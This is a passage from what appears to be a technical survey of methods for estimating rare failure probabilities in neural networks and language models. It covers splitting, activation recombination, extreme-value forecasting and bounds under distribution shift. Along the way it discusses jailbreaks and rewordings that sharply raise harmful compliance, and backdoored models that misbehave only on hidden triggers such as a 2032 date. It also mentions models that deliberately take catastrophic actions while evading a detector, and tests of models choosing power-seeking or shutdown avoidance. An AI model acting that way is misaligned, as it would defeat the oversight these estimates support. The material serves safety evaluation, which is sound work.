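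Ten independent restarts would all give this result about 99% of the time. Each restart takes about 550,000 model runs, and plain sampling with that many runs would have had more than a 40% chance of finding the jailbreak.

The mistake would be even harder to notice if the most advanced chemistry questions did cause harm, with a probability of one in a billion. The run would then end normally, with hundreds of harmful examples and an interval of 0.75 to 1.33 in a billion, even though the true risk was still about one in a million.

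The method would have worked with exact draws. Once the level is high enough that only one prompt in a thousand passes it, about one in a thousand of those that pass is a jailbreak. The thousands of replacements drawn after that point would almost certainly include a jailbreak.

### Splitting around single images

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues brought splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They estimated the fraction of small changes to an input that would make a network give the wrong answer. Their score is the network's rating of the highest-rated wrong answer minus its rating of the right one, so the network fails when the score reaches 0.

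One experiment compared splitting with formal verification on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172 violations.

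A violation found by splitting proves that the property is false, but finding none is only statistical evidence that it holds. A verifier confirmed the 328 correct verdicts of "no violation" by proving them. But splitting can also handle networks that are hard to verify. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare, and it took 5 to 15 minutes while plain sampling took about an hour.

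An algorithm that stops only when a failure occurs will never stop if none exists, so Webb and colleagues also end the run when the estimate falls below a chosen limit. In one experiment that limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A run that reaches the limit shows only that scores in the pool kept rising without a failure, not that the risk is close to that small.

In that experiment, the researchers compared splitting with certificates on 50 images of handwritten digits. As with an attack, the share of images on which splitting finds no failure is an upper limit on the share that is robust. The share with a certificate is a lower limit. The researchers could not compute certificates for the larger changes they tested because doing so took too much memory.

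### From single images to a distribution

A population estimate needs the local risk around many inputs, and running splitting on each one takes a lot of computation. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) runs splitting on some of the inputs and predicts the local risk around the others.

They draw handwritten characters from a generative model and apply 200 random changes to each. They use the average and spread of each character's scores to calculate how often the score would exceed 0 if it followed a normal distribution. They then run splitting on a subset of the characters, fit a straight line relating the logarithms of the two estimates, and use it to correct the normal-distribution estimates for the rest. This gives the share of characters whose local risk is below a given threshold.

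| Method | Characters | Characters with splitting | Time | Share with local risk below 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | Below 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 0 | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | no result | no result |
| Splitting only | 70 | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| Splitting and prediction | 800 | 60 | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

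The figures in brackets are standard deviations over 30 repetitions, in percentage points. The combined method varies less because it covers more characters. Li and colleagues infer that it is more accurate, because they consider all three methods unbiased. But a fitted line can be biased, and judging by the table, this one seems to be. The two splitting methods agree almost exactly at 10⁻⁵ but differ by 2.9 points at 10⁻¹⁵, nearly three times the standard error of that difference. The prediction assumes that the scores are close to normally distributed, and that assumption matters most in the extreme tail. Li and colleagues also found the method more reliable for smaller changes to the image.

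Even if these shares are exact, they put only loose bounds on the average risk. If 95% of characters have a local risk below 10⁻⁵, the average over randomly altered characters could be anywhere from about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5%.

### Splitting inside a language model

Small, useful moves between prompts are hard to make because changing one token can change the reply completely. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by working with the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes from a prompt. They use the last set before the model scores every possible next token. In the small models they tested, this set contains 512 numbers. The severity score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the tester can calculate it from these activations without running the whole model.

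The method depends on how often each set of activations occurs under D, and nobody has a formula for that. Parulekar and Liu therefore run the model on inputs from D, rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated, and fit a Student-t distribution to each rescaled value separately. This distribution gives extreme values a higher probability than a normal distribution does. In their tuning runs, settings that used a normal distribution typically had about five times the loss. The Markov chain moves through the fitted distribution, using its gradient to propose each step.

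The estimate is therefore the probability of failure under the fitted distribution. Removing correlation doesn't make the 512 numbers independent, and the fitted distribution can miss combinations of extreme values that tend to occur together. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their worst underestimates, especially on hexadecimal strings, to this mismatch in the tails rather than to a chain that moved too little. The sampler may also find activations that no real prompt produces.

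Splitting was tested on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The benchmark's activation-based method never did, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias, though its errors varied more from token to token.

Which method ranks first depends on how the evaluation penalises underestimates. When the penalty depends only on the factor by which an estimate is wrong, splitting beats the activation-based method on all three model sizes. When underestimates carry a much larger penalty, the activation-based method can win. One such penalty is the Itakura–Saito loss,

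q/e − ln(q/e) − 1,

where q is the true probability and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, while one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. At a factor of 100, the losses are 3.6 and 94. A method that usually guesses too high avoids the largest penalties even if it is less accurate overall.

This loss is also infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite, with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to penalise underestimates heavily. But even if a method tends to overestimate across a benchmark, its estimate for a particular failure may still be too low.

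### Using only prompts and replies

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents *RareTrap*, a tool that needs no access to the target model's internals. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space where a small second model, the surrogate, represents tokens. The token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. Small changes to the 200 numbers produce related prompts, so the Markov chain can move through the numbers while the target model receives ordinary text.

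The researchers measured two behaviours that waste computing power. The first is writing at least 20,000 tokens in reply to one prompt. The second is extreme repetition, which they scored by how few of the reply's two-, three- and four-token sequences were distinct. They tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on length.

Each estimate used between 200 and 3,700 replies. If at least 20 of the first 200 replies showed the behaviour, the researchers stopped and reported the observed rate. Otherwise, they extended the first pool to 1,000 replies and generated 900 new ones for each further level. With prompts from the same surrogate, the estimated probability of an excessively long reply ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning among the open-weight models. It was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6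 at its high reasoning setting.

These probabilities are far above one in a billion. If each level is ten times rarer than the last, reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about 8,200 replies, but nobody has checked the method's accuracy at probabilities that low. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the plain-sampling confidence interval each time. They claim accuracy only within the range these cases cover.

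Even in the range tested, the saving from splitting is useful but limited. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, splitting with 3,700 replies would give a relative error of about 17% if the draws were independent. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 replies for the same precision. The real saving is smaller because the chain's draws are correlated.

Ties between scores also cause errors. Suppose the threshold falls on a reply length shared by many prompts, so that 300 of the 1,000 prompts reach it. The tool's formula still uses 10% as the fraction that passes, instead of 30%, so the estimate is too low. The researchers acknowledge that ties can bias their results and that the tool doesn't yet correct for them. Counting the actual fraction that passes, as Webb and colleagues do, would avoid this error.

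The estimate also depends on which surrogate defines the distribution of prompts. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another, and both figures can be correct because the distributions differ. Neither applies to real traffic, since 40 tokens chosen this way rarely resemble a user's request. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts in the starting pool. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are controlled reference measures and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

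### Why splitting gives no guaranteed upper limit

The confidence interval from a splitting run accounts for random variation, but not for failures that the chain cannot reach. The argument about randomly placed failures in the section on importance sampling also applies here, so after a run that examines n inputs, no valid 95% upper limit can be below about 3/n.

The example run with a pool of 1,000 examines about 415,000 inputs, so its guaranteed limit can be no lower than about seven in a million, which is over 7,000 times the estimate of one in a billion. To rely on the estimate instead, the tester has to believe that the score leads to every important kind of failure.

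Splitting can give a guaranteed lower limit on the risk. If the tester fixes the levels in advance, draws the first pool at random from D, and uses only moves that preserve the right distribution, the estimate is unbiased even when the chain explores poorly. In the jailbreak example, about one run in a thousand would start with a jailbreak in the pool and report a risk of about one in a thousand, which offsets the underestimates from runs that miss it. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can be 20 or more times too high at most 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 gives a lower limit with 95% confidence. For Parulekar and Liu's method, this limit would apply only to the fitted distribution of activations, and the true risk under D could be lower.

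## Can risk be estimated when no failure has been found?

Importance sampling and splitting have to reach a failure before they can measure how often it happens, and some failures may be impossible to reach. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032, then does something harmful. A tester could put later dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that the other details don't fit.

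SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a model misbehaves only if the SHA-256 value of its prompt begins with 100 zeros. Finding such a prompt would take about 10³⁰ attempts. But anyone who found this rule inside the model could treat the bits as coin flips and estimate the probability of misbehavior as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Wu and Hilton use a similar example to show that estimating a probability can be far easier than finding an instance.

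### The argument for looking inside the model

The Alignment Research Center argues that developers need risk estimates that don't depend on finding a harmful input. Its argument assumes that the developer has a detector with a reasonable chance of catching catastrophic actions, and that a useful model can avoid triggering it. It also assumes that running the detector on every output in deployment would be too expensive, since otherwise the developer could block whatever it flagged.

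Testers must also be able to describe a distribution broad enough to include a triggering input, even if they can't write one themselves. For the 2032 example, Hilton suggests randomising the president's name and other details in the articles, hoping that some combination would be convincing.

When no failure has been found, we have to use the model's internals to work out what must coincide for one to occur. Suppose the detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and each respect corresponds to a feature of the model that is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for sampling to find one in practice.

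The last premise is that a rough estimate is enough, which matters because calculating such probabilities accurately is computationally infeasible in general. The estimate only has to distinguish a harmless model from one that sometimes deliberately chooses catastrophic actions. These actions are complex, so a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident. A model that sometimes chose them deliberately would produce them far more often, even if still very rarely.

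One reader objected in a reply to the post that verifiers already push ranges of values through networks and get very loose results. The author answered that a best guess should not widen as quickly as a proved bound, because it doesn't have to allow for the worst case at every layer. The author acknowledged that it would be hard to know whether such an estimate was reasonable, especially after a model had been trained to lower it.

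Another objection was that tracking how every pair of layers is related could take as much computation as training the model, and that the detector may itself involve many runs of a second model. The author hoped to track only the relationships that training had created and to treat the rest as random, but agreed that the plan was fairly unlikely to work out as hoped. Estimation is also harder for models that reason in text, because they commit to one token at every step, and estimates are hard to carry through such abrupt choices.

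The limit of about 3/n in earlier sections applies to testers who learn about a model only by examining inputs. This approach might in principle do better, because reading the weights could reveal more. But it gives a best guess, not an upper limit with a stated confidence.

### Recombining parts of activations

Wu and Hilton tested a simple method of this kind, quadratic logit decomposition, on their benchmark of small language models. In this benchmark, a model fails when it gives the target token the highest score. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the same final activations as Parulekar and Liu's splitting method.

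The tester runs the model on n random prompts and splits each prompt's activations into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. The tester then combines every first part with every remainder, including those from different prompts, and calculates the share of these n² combinations in which the target token would score highest.

As a simplified example, suppose the token wins if the two parts together contribute more than 4.5 to its lead over the other tokens. Five prompts give these values.

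| Prompt | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

No prompt has a total above 4.5, so counting failures gives an estimate of 0. But the first part from prompt 1 and the second part from prompt 3 add up to 5. This is the only one of the 25 combinations above 4.5, so the method's estimate is 1/25, or 4%.

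The benchmark's budget of 65,536 prompts gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The program doesn't have to check each one, because for any given second part, the first parts that make the target token win form a single unbroken range. It sorts the first parts and looks up how many fall in that range.

The method's advantage over plain sampling depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the failure. Suppose the parts are normally distributed and the failure probability is 10⁻⁹. If both parts contribute equally, about 32,000 prompts should be enough to produce a combination that causes the failure. If one part counts twice as much as the other, the method needs about 100,000 prompts. If only one part matters, it needs a billion, the same as plain sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore choose the direction of the shortest step from the average activations to a point where the target token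 has the highest score, measured after rescaling the activations so that they are uncorrelated.

Recombination also assumes that the two parts are independent, which removing correlation does not ensure. The two parts in the table are uncorrelated, but the second is always 1 when the first is 3 or −3, and it is 2 only when the first is 0. If that pattern holds for every prompt, the winning combination never occurs, and the true probability is 0, not 4%. If instead extreme values of the two parts tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low.

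The published squared errors imply that a typical estimate on the benchmark was wrong by a factor of about 7 for the one-layer model and 9 for the two larger ones, which is better than a constant guess. Giving the method many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits its accuracy. Parulekar and Liu later found overestimates for the rarest tokens, which would arise if extreme values of the two parts seldom occur together.

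The method can use the same runs to check many possible failures. In one test, it needed 65,536 runs in total for 256 target tokens, while the random-walk method needed about 98,000 runs for each token.

### Calculating averages without sampling

Quadratic logit decomposition still runs the model on random prompts, and it analyzes only the last layer. The Alignment Research Center also describes a method that uses no samples. It starts with the means and variances of the inputs and the correlations between inputs, then calculates the same quantities for each layer in turn, assuming that each layer's values are normally distributed. The general technique is called moment propagation, because means and variances are moments.

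When inputs to the two-neuron network from the section on certificates are spread evenly over the square, a has a mean of 1, b has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1/6. The ReLU barely changes a, which is almost always positive under the normal approximation. It changes b's mean to about 0.163 and its variance to about 0.057. Adding the two gives an output with an estimated mean of 1.164 and variance of 0.221, very close to the exact values of 1.167 and 0.222.

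A normal distribution with this mean and variance has 1.4% of its probability above the harmful level of 2.2. The true probability is 0, because branch and bound proved that the output never exceeds 2. So the method can describe typical outputs almost perfectly and still get the tail wrong. Hilton reports that his team had the same problem when they fitted normal distributions to language models' scores, which led them to the idea of recombining parts.

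Estimating layer by layer also loses information. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer recalculates it and checks that the two answers agree. They always do, but a layer-by-layer estimate treats the answers as two unrelated coin flips and gives a 50% probability that they agree. The center considers this a fundamental flaw and thinks a better method would have to model all the layers together.

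Theory is easier for wide networks with random weights. Each neuron adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so its value is close to normally distributed. Hilton's team began with a single ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs, and estimated the probability that every output neuron is positive. Their algorithm goes through the neurons one at a time and maintains a polynomial approximation to the distribution. They proved that its accuracy improves with computation at least as fast as sampling does, and in experiments it improved slightly faster. That comparison counts one term of the polynomial as one sample, although a term takes more computation.

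In October 2025, Hilton said the team was close to a method that would outperform sampling on random networks with several layers. The method estimates a network's average output, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a rare event. He expects trained networks to be much harder, because training creates structure that the method would have to find and use.

His team conjectures that if sampling can estimate a quantity, some calculation based on the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. The calculation may need a hint, such as the location of a hidden trigger, but the tester lacks that hint for a failure like the one in 2032.

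### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can use extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to forecast failures without understanding the network. They measure how close each prompt comes to causing harm, then extrapolate from the highest values. One reason to prefer this to importance sampling or splitting, according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), is that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

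Jones and colleagues use the per-input risk p(x) as the measure of closeness and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)).

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. They assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. One prompt in n should then score above −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion turns this score back into a probability.

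Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the size of the highest risk's exponent by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, or by a quarter, and the forecast applies the same reduction to each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Highest risk expected | Basis |
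|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 1 million | 3 in 1,000 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the information. The researchers evaluated 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model but leaves out harmful answers worded differently.

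Extreme-value forecasts of the highest risk were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

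The highest risk differs from the population risk, P. To get closer to P, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one reply. They made the forecast by drawing random risks from the measured distribution and its fitted tail. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. They found that the chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when no single prompt has a high risk.

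In a smaller test, the researchers measured risk by sampling replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and were right 75% of the time about whether the highest risk would exceed one half. The researchers also tested whether system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average forecast error there was only about 15%, but the questions were multiple-choice, which may not reflect how the model acts when it has more freedom.

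Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful sentence with importance-sampling estimates of p(x) for all harmful replies. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts (309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times), and the forecasts closely matched the other 70%. Rewording one request raised the estimated risk for Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015.

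This was a fairly easy test because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The researchers also split the prompts at random, so almost every request in the deployment set had at least one rewording in the evaluation set. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

### Extrapolating from a less safe copy

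In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri keep the prompt fixed and extrapolate from one model to another. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse. At each token, they blend the two models' scores, weighting the original by α and the copy by 1 − α. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several values of α, then extend the trend to α = 1, which is the original model.

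The logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in α wherever the rate was below 50%. For example, if the blend complies in 10% of replies at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of one in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues' extrapolated estimate, in the section on importance sampling, relies on a similar straight line.

Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the model refused 100 times in a row and tried to identify which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. They report that their method needs up to 30 times fewer replies for this than plain sampling. This saving is for sorting prompts, not for estimating rates. They scored methods only on how the estimates ranked the prompts, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too low could still get a perfect score.

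Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they compared it with used the altered copy directly as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to reduce error.

### When a separate cause breaks the trend

All these forecasts assume that the trend in the data continues beyond the data. Suppose ordinary prompts follow the table of forecasts above exactly, but one prompt in 100,000 is the jailbreak from the four-prompt assistant, with a risk of 0.2. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of not including the jailbreak. If it doesn't, the scores lie on a perfect line, and the forecast for the highest risk in a million queries is 0.003. But a million queries would include about ten jailbreaks, so the highest risk would almost certainly be 0.2, nearly 70 times the forecast.

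The error in the expected amount of harm is about as large. The fitted curve implies about 0.03 harmful outputs per million queries, but the jailbreak adds two more per million. The tester would need to sample about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the jailbreak at least once. Extreme value forecasting therefore requires a sample that includes every important kind of prompt, even though it doesn't require any harmful outputs.

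Extrapolating between models can fail in the same way. Suppose the refusal trend gives one harmful reply in 100,000 for the original model, as in the example above, but the model also misreads the request and answers harmfully once in 1,000 replies, whatever the value of α. These misreadings barely change the rates at α = 0.6 and 0.7. At higher values, a sample of 100 replies would often contain no harmful ones, so the line would still give about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the true rate.

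Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in extreme value forecasts into parts. Random variation in the highest evaluation scores makes forecasts from ten points too high on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it. If the tail is not quite straight, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the evaluation is missing a rare kind of input, the forecast is too low.

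They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set (2,050 prompts) was only about eight times as large as the evaluation set (250 prompts).

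If a model's behaviour on common prompts contains little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no formula can reliably forecast one from the other. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model to make its risks easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split the training prompts into a small set and a large one, use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block adjustments that would improve a forecast by making a prompt riskier.

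In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3. The training can correct only for kinds of prompt in its training set, so a jailbreak missing from both the training and the evaluation prompts could still make the forecast far too low.

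## Does the bound still hold when real use differs from the test distribution?

Every bound so far applies to T, the distribution that the tester sampled from. Let P_T be the average of p(x) over inputs drawn from T. The developer wants to know P, the average over the deployment distribution D. If the tester knew both distributions exactly, importance weights would convert P_T into P. Usually the tester knows at most how much T and D could differ, and a transfer bound uses that to put a limit on P.

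### Carrying a risk from one distribution to another

The most useful thing to know is how much more common any input can become. If D(x) is at most c times T(x) for every x, then

P = Σ D(x) · p(x) ≤ c · Σ T(x) · p(x) = c · P_T.

If no input is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, a test risk of one in a million means a risk of at most one in 100,000 in real use.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², limits the ratio w(x) = D(x)/T(x) on average instead of for every input. It is the variance of w over test inputs. P is the average of w(x) · p(x) over T, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square of that average is at most the average of w² times the average of p². The average of w² is 1 + χ². The average of p² is at most P_T, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never increases it. So

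P ≤ √((1 + χ²) · P_T).

Applying the same argument to w − 1 gives P ≤ P_T + √(χ² · P_T), which is the better formula when the shift is small.

The total variation distance, Λ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that T and D give to any set of inputs. It equals the sum of D(x) − T(x) over the inputs that are more common in real use. An input can't add more to the risk than the increase in its own frequency, so

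P ≤ P_T + Λ.

Real traffic often contains familiar inputs in new proportions, plus a few entirely new ones. Let η be the sum of D(x) − c · T(x) over the inputs where D(x) exceeds c · T(x). The part of D(x) up to c · T(x) contributes at most c · P_T to P, and the excess contributes at most η, so P ≤ c · P_T + η. Setting c = 1 gives the total variation bound again.

| What the tester knows about the shift | Limit on P when P_T is 10⁻⁶ |
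|---|---|
| No input is more than 10 times as common | 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, except for an excess of 0.01% of traffic | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total variation distance of 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |

### Why small shifts destroy small bounds

Suppose certain prompts always produce harm and make up one in a million test inputs. In real use they make up one in a thousand, and everything else keeps its proportions. The total variation distance is just under 0.001 and χ² is just under 1, yet the risk has risen a thousandfold, so the last two limits in the table are nearly tight. The shift has to be small compared with the risk, and a distance of 0.001 is small only compared with the whole of the traffic. Keeping P below two in a million would require a total variation distance of at most one in a million.

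The four-prompt assistant shows the same effect. When a forum post made the jailbreak a thousand times as common, P rose to about 0.2%. The ratio bound, with c = 1,000, gives 0.4%, the chi-squared bound gives 0.7%, and the total variation bound gives 1.0%. All three are within a factor of five of the true value, but a tester would have needed to know about the forum post to calculate them.

Checking that a shift is small takes as much real traffic as measuring P directly. A sample of n real queries can easily miss new prompts that make up less than about 3/n of the traffic. As with certificates on sampled inputs, no valid method can therefore give a 95% upper limit on Λ below about 3/n. Showing that Λ is below one in a million takes at least three million real queries. A tester with that many could run the model on them instead, and finding no harm would bound P without transferring a bound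 from the test distribution.

Blohm and colleagues prove a transfer bound for their guarantee about a classifier's confident answers, which limits the share that fall short of the claimed radius to ε/p_min. If the sampled distribution is at a total variation distance of Λ from the real one, the limit becomes

(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

If the real distribution differs from the sampled one by up to Λ, a region of counterexamples with a probability below ε in the sampled distribution has a probability below ε + Λ in the real one. The share of confident answers, which must be at least p_min, can also shrink by up to Λ. With the main settings, ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a shift of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%, and a shift of 0.005 removes the guarantee.

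Extra sampling does not protect against this. For the smaller sample, with ε = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, the same shift raises the limit only from 5% to 7%. After the shift, the smaller sample gives the stronger guarantee, though it covers a different range of confidence levels.

In their experiments the shift was probably much larger than 0.001. A program that recognised the noise they added could tell their sampled images from real ones almost every time, which puts Λ close to 1. The guarantees mostly held anyway. Excluding the two groups of runs in which failures clustered, 5 of 180 runs (2.8%) failed, against a permitted 1%. The theorem has to allow for a shift concentrated on the worst inputs, which adding noise to every image does not produce.

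### What a certified radius adds

Total variation ignores how far inputs move. If a new camera brightens every photograph slightly, no old photograph recurs exactly, so Λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to divergence measures in general and uses the Wasserstein distance instead.

A coupling pairs test inputs with inputs from real use while preserving how often each input occurs in its own distribution. The Wasserstein distance, W, is the smallest average distance between paired inputs that any coupling can achieve.

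Region certificates combine naturally with this distance. Suppose that for all but a share s of test inputs, a verifier has proved that nothing within distance r gives a harmful output. Then

P ≤ s + W/r.

The proof uses a pair (X, Y) drawn from the coupling with the smallest average distance, W, where X comes from the test distribution and Y from real use. If Y gives a harmful output, either X has no such certificate or Y is more than r away from X. The first case has probability s. The second has probability at most W/r, because if more than that share of pairs were over r apart, the average distance would exceed W.

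With s at one in a million, r = 0.5 and W = 0.001, the limit is 0.2%. It is this large because the average distance can be small even when a few inputs move far. Every input might have moved by 0.001, which the certificates easily cover, or one input in 500 might have moved by 0.5, which they just fail to cover. If the tester also knows that the average squared distance is at most 0.001², the second term falls to 0.001²/0.5², or four in a million. If no input moves further than r, the second term disappears and P is at most s. The tester still has to estimate s from a sample, so the limit cannot go below 3/n.

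Kumar and colleagues avoid the verifier by adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, so that moving an input a short distance barely changes how often the model answers correctly. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a shift of W changes the accuracy by at most about 0.4 · W/σ when W is small. With σ = 0.5 and W = 0.1, that is 8 percentage points. The exact limit for one pair of inputs also applies to the average over a coupling, because it is a concave function of distance and so spreading the same average movement unevenly cannot raise the bound.

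Kumar and colleagues' method needs only one noisy copy per input, and certifying the whole distribution takes about as many samples as ordinary randomized smoothing needs for one image. They tested it on small photographs whose colour, hue, brightness or saturation changed. For colour, they measured distance by the size of the adjustment, so doubling the intensity of red counts as a distance of 1 even though it alters almost every pixel. The guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an unprotected model achieved after the shift. For small changes of hue, the guarantee almost equalled the measured accuracy of a model trained on noisy images.

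These guarantees are useful for accuracy measured in percent. For a risk of one in a million, the same formula with σ = 0.5 would allow inputs to move by only about a millionth on average. The method also assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input moves.

### What distance could mean for text

That last assumption fails for text if distance is the number of tokens changed. Replacing "adult" with "child" in a question about a medicine dose is the smallest possible edit, and it can turn a safe reply into a dangerous one. Certifying even a small radius is also a lot of work, because with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 965,000 neighbours that differ in one token and 440 billion that differ in two.

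Measuring distance by meaning instead would put rewordings of a request close together, but a model's risk can differ greatly between them. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million on a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% on the rewording "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" For Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest rewording raised the estimate from about one in eight million to 28%, and for Qwen2.5-7B, from two in 10,000 to 45%. Each high figure is the largest of 25 estimates, so chance may have inflated it a little, but the researchers confirmed by plain sampling that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful replies much sooner.

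A certificate whose radius included those rewordings would be false. A tester who used only the original wording would badly underestimate the risk in real use. If users chose equally among the 26 versions, Phi-4's average risk on this request would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the figure for the original.

### Users who look for failures

Users reword prompts without any bad intent. A user who wants a harmful reply undermines the estimate more by choosing inputs based on their results. The user tries different prompts until one works, then keeps using it and perhaps shares it.

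A prompt found this way is like the prompt behind a randomly chosen harmful output. In the four-prompt assistant, such prompts have an average risk of about 10%. If only one query in 10,000 came from people reusing a prompt that had worked, P would rise to 14 in a million.

Automated red-teaming tools select prompts in the same way, so Eshra and colleagues don't treat the tools' success rates as probabilities. Real attackers also keep changing their prompts after the test ends.

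### Guarantees for every prompt

If p(x) is at most u for every possible x, then P is at most u whatever D is, and attackers cannot push the probability above u by choosing x carefully. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) seeks guarantees of this kind for assistants with a narrow purpose. A model is domain-certified if the probability that it produces an output outside its intended subject has an upper bound that holds even against an adversary. The paper's method for building such systems is VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal).

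A simple rejection scheme can give a bound that holds for all prompts at once. Suppose a developer trains a second model, G, only on text about tax, and G never sees the user's prompt. The main model proposes a reply y. The system returns y only if the main model's probability for it, given the prompt, is at most c times G's probability for it. Otherwise the system rejects y and tries again, up to k times, before refusing to answer.

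Each attempt returns a particular reply y with probability at most c · G(y). If the main model gives y a higher probability than that, the system dismisses it. Adding up over the attempts and over all off-topic replies gives

probability of an off-topic reply ≤ k · c · G(off-topic).

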